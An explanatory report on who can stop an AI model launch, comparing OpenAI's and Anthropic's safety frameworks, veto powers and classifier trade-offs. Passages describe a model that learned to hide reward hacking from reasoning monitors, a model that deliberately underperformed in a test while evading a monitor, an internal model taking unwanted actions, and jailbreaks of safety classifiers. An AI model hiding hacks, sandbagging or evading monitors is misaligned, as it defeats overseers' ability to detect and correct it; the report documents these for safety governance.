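# Who Can Stop an AI Model Launch When Safeguards Teams and Training Teams Disagree

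## The two teams and what a launch veto is

Companies that build large AI models divide the work of releasing one between two teams. The training team produces the model through pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and post-training, in which further examples and rewards shape its behavior. The safeguards team builds and runs the protections around the released model. Many of these are classifiers, separate models that check what users type or what the main model writes and flag or block content they classify as harmful. The safeguards team also does runtime monitoring, which means watching the model and its users during operation to catch and stop harm, and it sets and enforces the rules on who gets access.

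Suppose a company has finished training a model and has told customers they will have it in two weeks. The model does well on every test the training team cares about. But the classifier that should stop people from using the model to break into computer systems still lets too many harmful requests through, and the safeguards team wants another month. Someone has to make the go/no-go decision, the final choice of whether to release the model. The safeguards team holds a launch veto if it can refuse the release and nobody else in the company can overrule it. If its refusal is only advice, or if a more senior person can set it aside, the team has less power than a veto.

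Parts of this scene occur in real launches. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Google's new model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and the model opened to the public on 13 October. Those dates do not imply a dispute inside Google. But once a company has announced a model, every day of delay visibly hurts the company.

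### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. During internal deployment, company staff use the model while the company tests and closely monitors its behaviour. External deployment is the release to customers, when safeguards have to work against misuse at scale.

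The training team gets its evidence first because it can score unfinished versions of the model during training. It usually has a long series of results by the time anyone discusses a launch date. The safeguards team has to test the nearly finished model together with its protections, and much of that work cannot start until the model exists. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides the tests of the model's misuse safeguards into coverage of dangerous subjects and robustness against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's protections.

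The safeguards team may also learn late how strong its protections must be, because that depends on the results of the capability tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections and Sonnet 4 under the lighter Level 2, according to their May 2025 system card (the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards). OpenAI puts its evidence on capabilities and safeguards in separate documents. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company would add Safeguards Reports to its existing Capabilities Reports, and that both would inform deployment decisions.

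Staff use then turns up problems that neither team found in testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes one such case. OpenAI had given some employees limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. A pause at this stage inconveniences colleagues but doesn't cut off paying customers, as it would after release.

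Some evidence about a model does not exist until months after launch. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This matters to a safeguards team because monitors often read the reasoning for signs of trouble. Nobody knew about this ability at launch because the benchmark that measures it came later.

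The case for shipping therefore tends to be complete before the case for waiting is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes having part of the argument earlier. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now.

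### What the teams disagree about

Any system that refuses requests, whether a classifier or the model itself, makes two kinds of mistake. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) measures both for the model: how often it refuses harmless prompts that look harmful, and how often it answers harmful prompts unsafely. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Moving that threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

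A hypothetical example shows why this leads to arguments. A service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. At a strict setting, the classifier misses five of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000. At a looser setting, it misses twenty and wrongly blocks 0.1%, or about 1,000. The two teams can agree on all of these figures and still disagree about the launch, because they must also judge how many harmless requests it is acceptable to block in order to stop one more harmful one. That depends on what the harmful request could lead to. A classifier that misses twenty working attacks on a hospital network needs a stricter setting than one that misses twenty offensive jokes. The people who would be held responsible for missing those attacks are also rarely the ones who read users' complaints about refusals.

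Every check also takes computing power and time on each query, a burden Anthropic has measured for its own classifiers. Anthropic's page tracking its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 that was plainly designed around this problem. The plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower background monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The real-time classifier would update its score with each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, so the user would not have to wait for a check of the finished answer. Heavier analysis would run separately, with a small, cheap model scanning first and a stronger one examining only what seemed suspicious. This saves time and money, but a background check may find a harmful answer after the user already has it. When the training team asks for a faster product, it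 may in effect be asking the safeguards team to detect some harm after the fact instead of preventing it.

Late changes to the model cause a different problem. Training teams keep improving a model until close to release, and each round of post-training can change what it can do and how it phrases its answers. A classifier that performed well on last month's version may perform worse on the current one, and the only way to find out is to test again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. It lists further post-training among the things that could undermine an earlier finding of acceptable risk, and provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points such as the release of an updated model. It also treats a single round of capability testing as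 a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. The safest course for the safeguards team is to freeze the model weeks before launch, but the training team would then lose those weeks of improvement.

Finally, the teams can agree that a problem exists but disagree about where to fix it. The training team can retrain the model, or the safeguards team can filter its inputs and outputs. The DeepMind researchers favour more work on Gemini's training, at the step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example responses. They found that this step has a large effect on the model's safety behaviour and plan to intervene there. Retraining removes the fault at its source, but it takes time and makes earlier test results out of date. The safeguards team can add a filter quickly and update it after launch, but anyone who gets past it can still reach the underlying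 behaviour. OpenAI used both approaches for its long-running model. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and it built the new monitor. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative, then tuned them to interrupt less often, which is the same threshold argument applied to the company's own staff.

### A training error that hid shortcuts from monitors

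Retraining and filtering affect each other, which complicates the choice between them. Google has published an example with numbers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, which means the model finds a way to earn a high score without properly doing the task.

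If the grader sees only the finished solution, the model can escape the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in ways that don't show in the solution. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can escape more easily by continuing to cheat but no longer writing about it. During this run, according to the passage of the safety report that Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

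A safeguards team that tracked the model's own words would have seen the problem shrink by more than half while it was actually growing. A monitor that relied entirely on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of the run and at most 64% at the end. Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

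The run was small and produced no production model, so the mistake affected no launch. Google gives it as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. It also matters for who should have a say and when, because a decision made during training, long before anyone schedules a release review, can weaken the evidence the safeguards team later has to rely on. A team that joins only at the end may have no way of knowing this has happened.

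### Five powers over a launch

People often say that a safety team "signed off" on a launch or "had concerns" about it, but you can't tell from either phrase what the team had the power to do. The table separates five such powers, with examples that continue the late classifier scenario.

| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Give advice that the decision-maker may ignore | The safeguards lead writes that the release should wait a month, and the company may ship anyway |
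| Hold | Delay the release until someone meets a stated condition | The model waits until the classifier catches 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests |
| Block | Refuse the release | A reviewer declines to approve the model, and it does not ship on that approval route |
| Override | Overrule someone else's refusal | The chief executive reads the reviewer's refusal and ships the model |
| Reverse | Undo a decision already taken | A week after launch, the company withdraws the model |

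A launch veto is a block that nobody in the organisation can override, whatever the organisation calls it. For example, if a release requires two signatures, each signatory has a launch veto as long as nobody else can sign in their place or change the rule in time for the launch.

A hold's strength depends on who judges whether its condition has been met. It can last as long as a block if the safeguards team decides when its own classifier is good enough, but it may end within hours if the training team decides. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes a hold on training rather than on a launch. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

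The power to reverse, unlike the others, comes too late to undo some effects of a launch. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it but cannot recall answers that users already have. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall those either. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that when a decision is irreversible, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They distinguish stopping a system from recommending a stop or requesting a delay, and count only the power to stop as an answer to their question.

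### The right to decide and control of the decision

Written rules can understate or overstate a team's power over a launch. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information. Economists have modeled the gap between the two. A chief executive may have the sole right to approve a launch yet always follow the safeguards team's assessment, because nobody else understands the classifier results. The team then has a great deal of real authority but no formal authority. A safeguards lead whose signature the rules require, but who receives the final version of the model two days before an announced launch, has formal authority but little real authority.

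Rosenbacke and colleagues name four things a person needs to use a power to stop: information, authority, independence and time. A company can grant authority with a sentence in a policy, but the other three depend on how it runs its launches. Time is especially scarce for the safeguards team because of the order in which evidence arrives. Rosenbacke and colleagues say independence requires that the challenger's pay and promotion not depend on the launch going ahead. They regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. But they warn against judging control by the number of stops, because the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure. This seems right, since a team that has never blocked a launch may be powerless, or it may be so influential that the training team fixes problems before asking for approval.

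Companies rarely publish rules that name these two teams. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) exceeds an acceptable level, unless further measures reduce it. This rule can hold back a launch, but it does not specify who decides that the risk is too high. The framework's section on responsibility assigns legal compliance to two corporate entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. For details of how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers to an appendix of another policy, the Preparedness Framework. Recommendations from an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, inform the written justification for accepting the risk. To find out whether the people who build the classifiers can stop a launch, an outsider has to work out from the documents who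 writes the assessment, who must sign off on the release, and who can approve it despite an objection.

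## OpenAI: an advisory group that recommends and a chief executive who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on severe risks from its models. Under its rules, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each launch the policy covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

The policy covers a narrow set of dangers. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no ready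 precedent and needs safeguards even during development. Disagreements between the two teams about other matters, such as how often a chatbot should refuse awkward questions, need not go to the Safety Advisory Group.

### One launch, step by step

In the earlier example of the model whose cyber classifier is not ready, OpenAI would first have to establish that the framework applies. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, and an older model if a change in its deployment makes the existing reports out of date. The Safety Advisory Group has the final say in unclear cases, which is one of the few decisions it makes itself.

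Staff then run automated tests. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a slower investigation, for example by human experts. A model that can attack a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish on its own is rated High for cybersecurity.

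The safeguards team's evidence goes into the next step, the Safeguards Report, which lists how the launch could lead to severe harm, matches each risk with protections, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the residual risk. OpenAI chooses a metric and a target for each safeguard. To show that it has guarded against misuse, the company can make any of three claims: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or only trustworthy people have access. If a classifier misses its target, the first two claims look weak, and restricting access may be the only protection the company can have ready by the launch date.

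The advisory group reads both reports and can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise, it can request more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different launch conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The options don't include a flat recommendation against release, though recommending a safeguard that takes six months to build would have much the same effect. In this case, the group might recommend giving the model's cyber abilities only to vetted security firms until the classifier improves.

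The training team may reply that a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker protections. The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response, but only after rigorously confirming the competitor's release and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

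The framework never puts a number on "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the 2025 version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he complained that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how much assurance OpenAI needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If the safeguards lead thinks a classifier that catches 90% of attacks is inadequate and the head of training thinks it is fine, neither can settle the argument by pointing to the policy.

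### What Appendix B gives the chief executive

All three findings are recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", the framework's term for the chief executive or a designated person. Appendix B gives that person the final decision on whether to go ahead with every launch and whether to accept any residual risk. The same person is responsible for providing resources for safeguards, and so has a large influence on how soon the classifier will be ready.

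Leadership also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a worried majority cannot outvote a chair who is content to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would question the group's independence, since members who want to stay depend on leadership, whose plans they may have to criticize.

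OpenAI added, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This means the group cannot delay a launch by failing to meet or by leaving its review unfinished. If it asks for two more weeks of tests, the chief executive decides whether to wait.

This is slightly at odds with the main text of the framework, in which OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Read alone, that commitment would hold the launch, but the introduction lets leadership reject the group's recommendations, and the appendix lets leadership accept the residual risk. The person under the most pressure to ship can therefore also be the one who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. On paper, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend but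 cannot hold or block a launch. The safeguards team is further from the decision, because its evidence reaches the chief executive through the group.

Overruling the group would still leave a written record. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee can report a suspected violation. A chief executive who launched against written advice would have to expect colleagues to find out, and might be confronted with that advice after an accident. Few executives would do that lightly, so the group may have much more authority than the appendix suggests.

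The board may reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. It could stop a launch by acting before the release, but if it acts afterwards, some of the effects may be irreversible. Appendix B sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the release, so the board can act beforehand only if someone tells it in time.

### What changed after the 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already had the same basic arrangement of an advisory group, a chief executive who decides, and a board that can reverse the decision. It also included the sentence about filibusters. Version 2 changed several of the provisions around this arrangement.

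| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the advisory group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What the board receives | Monthly reports and the group's cases, without having to ask | Visibility into processes, and reports when it requires them |
| Limit on deployment | A risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards | High capability allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
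| Outside checks | Independent auditors examine the evaluations | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and good testers are available |
| Emergency review | The Preparedness team can request it | "We" can request it |

The change in what the board receives seems the most important for a disputed launch. Under the beta, the advisory group's chair sent each case to the board and the chief executive at the same time, so a director could learn of the group's concerns before the launch without already knowing to ask. Under version 2, directors have a right to demand reports, but they first need a reason to demand one. Leadership may well still send them everything, but version 2 no longer requires it to.

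OpenAI had a decent technical reason for dropping the deployment score. It used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place and look for a lower result, which version 2 calls a flawed approach. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but that score is little help in predicting what happens when someone finds a way around the refusals. Checking each protection separately gives better evidence. But the old rule named a level above which OpenAI would not deploy, while the new one depends on someone judging whether the safeguards are sufficient.

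The beta also assigned a Preparedness team to run the evaluations and write the monthly reports. Version 2 does not name the team that writes either of its two reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in Version 2, saying it does not fit the criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument unpersuasive. He accepted that some answers to AI persuasion have to come from society as a whole but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. Because persuasion is no longer tracked, a safeguards team worried about manipulation before a launch has to raise it through some other process.

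The beta included two worked scenarios, which version 2 left out. In the first, a new model reaches "high" risk for persuasion. In the second, a forecast puts a future model at "critical" for cybersecurity. In both, staff report the risk, the advisory group agrees with them, leadership agrees with the group, and the board does not overrule anyone. Neither scenario covers a case in which the chief executive wants to launch and the group does not.

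### A Critical model before a new version

When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. Its main instruction for such a model was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The detailed examples of safeguards in the appendices are for the High level.

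On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

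OpenAI does not seem to have released the new version of its Preparedness Framework before it launched Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI used the framework both to designate the model Critical and to judge its safeguards sufficient for release. The post gives the same two conditions for Critical as version 2.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and it published a good deal about them. In its cyber jailbreak tests, for instance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account-level monitoring add protection beyond the model's own refusals. But the framework has no Critical standard for judging whether 91.5% was enough. OpenAI was working out what protections a Critical model needed while deciding whether Astra had them, and under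 Appendix B the chief executive had the final say on both.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The strongest check on the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors. OpenAI created it in 2024 as it began training its next frontier model, ITPro reported in *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model*. Under Appendix B, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and require information from leadership, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision.

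OpenAI has described the committee's powers more strongly elsewhere. In September 2024 it said that the committee, along with the full board, could hold a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, while restructuring its commercial business, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under these, the committee stays with the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require safety measures up to and including blocking a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The chief executive cannot override that block. The foundation's full board presumably could, but the committee's power is still the closest thing to a launch veto in OpenAI's structure.

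It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the committee has ever used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September 2026, OpenAI presented the delays to Astra as its own choice and did not mention the committee. The committee may have asked for the delays privately, or it may only have been told about them.

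The committee is also far removed from the people who build classifiers. Its directors do not run the tests, and Appendix B provides no way for a safeguards lead with doubts about a launch to reach them except through the advisory group and leadership. The committee's power to halt a release helps that lead most if the committee regularly sees the Safeguards Report itself, including the section on the limits of the evidence.

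### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 exists mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document is broader in some respects. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the older policy. It also restores harmful manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI regards its methods in that area as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

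It also adds a second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee these risks for European purposes. The text does not give them an explicit power to stop a launch.

Most of the other additions concern how the rules can be changed. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, executives and several other officers can propose amendments, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to loosen the framework quietly during a dispute about a particular model. The document adds little about how to resolve such a dispute, because it leaves the details of deployment decisions to Appendix B. In November 2026 OpenAI separately announced reviews between the stages from research to release.

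### What system cards disclose about the decision

Some of OpenAI's system cards have named the advisory group. The April 2025 card for the models o3 and o4-mini stated that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in any tracked category. It did not say whether the group's members agreed.

The Preparedness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "we determined" to introduce its conclusions that Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but fell short of High in self-improvement. This wording does not separate the advisory group's finding from the chief executive's decision, so a reader cannot tell whether the two differed.

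The card discloses more about the evidence than about who weighed it. In one experiment, testers told the model to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, reported that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitoring works when the model acts as an agent.

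A safeguards lead could have read those results and asked for another month. Someone else could have reasonably replied that the model misbehaved in these tests because the testers told it to, and that in a different experiment a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. This would have been a serious disagreement about whether to ship, and the card contains evidence for both positions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company publishes its reasoning for a deployment decision, with redactions where necessary, but it does not have to publish votes or minority opinions, or reveal whether anyone inside held the losing position.

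### One decider or several veto points

Mowshowitz's main objection to the arrangement is that it has no veto points, meaning places where someone other than the chief executive can make a final decision to say no. In Appendix B, everyone below the chief executive only gives advice. A careful chief executive will usually follow it. But a company needs safety rules most when its leader is in a hurry, and the process then depends on that leader's judgment. The committee's power to halt a release partly answers the objection, since it is a veto point above the chief executive, but the company's technical staff still have no veto.

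The design is defensible. When one person makes the decision, everyone knows whom to blame if it goes wrong, whereas five signatories may each assume that the others have checked. A panel with a veto can also become timid, because it gets the blame for a bad launch and no credit for a good one. Deadlock can be unsafe too. If a released model has a serious flaw and the fix is an updated model, the update may need its own review, and a group that could stall the decision might leave the flawed version in use for weeks.

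The power to act without the advisory group also lets the chief executive withdraw a model quickly, without calling a meeting. That is a good reason to let one person stop a launch alone, but a much weaker reason to let the same person start one alone. OpenAI could separate the two powers by requiring the group's consent to release a High or Critical model, with an exception for urgent fixes. The exception would need careful drafting, because a training team with a deadline could describe almost any new model as a fix for the old one.

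## Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's rules require two people to approve a launch, whereas at OpenAI one person can do so. The two are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic published this policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It still requires both approvals, but the revisions changed what the two must be convinced of before approving a launch and when the board learns of their decision.

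### Two approvals under version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. It set capability thresholds and named the safeguards a model would need at each one. For instance, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

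Staff then wrote a Safeguards Report, arguing that the protections met the standard and making a recommendation about deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the officer, who made "the ultimate determination" and settled any questions about the release. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision, the report and any staff feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a small body of outsiders, meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, that chooses most of the company's directors.

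This appears to give both the chief executive and the officer a veto over launches. The officer's duties included approving relevant deployment decisions, so a launch without that approval would have broken the policy. But the policy did not specify what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or whether the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses. So the officer could block a launch for as long as he kept the job. He could also order a full assessment of a model that had not met the usual triggers for one, and limit further training of a model just below a threshold.

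Version 2.2 was more specific about what to do if the safeguards were not ready. The chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for certain subjects or making the automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. If none was safe enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. An unfinished classifier therefore blocked the unrestricted release, but the two people who judged whether to lift the block also wanted to announce the model.

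### Claude Opus 4 and the classifier it needed

Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had not established that it did. In one trial in the system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those helped by Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, compared with about 1.7 times for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the less strict ASL-2.

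Before the release, Anthropic had to map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and show through red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. It also needed a way to find and fix new jailbreaks quickly, ongoing monitoring, rules for exempting trusted users, and a plan for copies of the model running on other companies' platforms. A separate standard covered theft of the model's weights. The classifiers were the main layer of defence and narrowly targeted help with these weapons, so most customers would rarely notice them.

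The policy set no pass mark for the red-teaming. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that a principled threshold would depend on factors such as how good its monitoring was and how fast it could respond to a jailbreak. This is reasonable, but like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", it left the threshold undefined.

Anthropic also changed the standard eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. The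 argument is plausible, and the change had nothing to do with the classifier, but the change does show how a company can meet a standard partly by adjusting it. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

The Opus 4 launch suggests that a rule written in advance gets work on safeguards started early. Anthropic published its plans for the classifiers in October 2024, seven months before it had a model that needed them. It reported no dispute between its teams over Opus 4, so the launch is not an example of a safeguards team winning an argument.

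### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers write a list of rules, called the constitution, for which content to allow and which to block. A language model then uses the rules to generate thousands of example conversations, including translated and disguised ones, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. When a new kind of attack appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new training data.

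Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in their sample, and the model used 23.7% more computing power.

On a service with a million requests a day, refusing an extra 0.38% would mean 3,800 more refusals daily. If the service ran on 1,000 servers, it would need another 237, which the training team would probably prefer to use for other work. The safeguards team could fairly say that a 4.4% success rate is still high. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of succeeding, someone who made 50 different attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. One success would provide much less than a complete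 set of instructions for a weapon, and account monitoring may catch the person first, but the risk from repeated attempts is why the classifier couldn't be the only layer of protection.

The version that best resisted human attackers was one Anthropic could not sell, because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic put a version online for public testing that was less restrictive and needed less computing power. Within about a week, four people had got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

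In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the protection use much less computing power. Their first stage includes a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the main model's internal calculations. The model does those calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no extra work. If the first stage flags an exchange as suspicious, a stronger classifier checks the question and answer together. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power but doesn't annoy the user, so the researchers can make that stage very sensitive.

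| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours on a stricter early version, with no universal jailbreak | Over 1,700 hours, with no universal jailbreak |

The hypothetical service would refuse about 500 ordinary requests a day instead of 3,800 and would need ten extra servers, which leaves the training team little to object to. But the improvement took about a year, and biological weapons are an easy case in one respect, since few customers have a reason to ask about them. A classifier for cyberattacks has to distinguish attackers from security engineers who ask almost identical questions.

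Anthropic has also tried to get evidence about its classifiers sooner. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all its bug bounty participants combined. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. A safeguards team with a tool like this could attack a new model's classifier before launch instead of waiting months for outsiders.

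### The promises to pause that version 3.0 dropped

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 kept that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

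Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this division. Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December 2026.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards meet the standard | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Explain in a report whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |
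| A released model lacks the required protections and interim measures fail | Withdraw it and substitute a weaker model | No general promise to withdraw it |
| A model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not ready | Pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | No separate rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
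| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | No separate rule | Delay until Anthropic's protections are as good, as far as it can tell |

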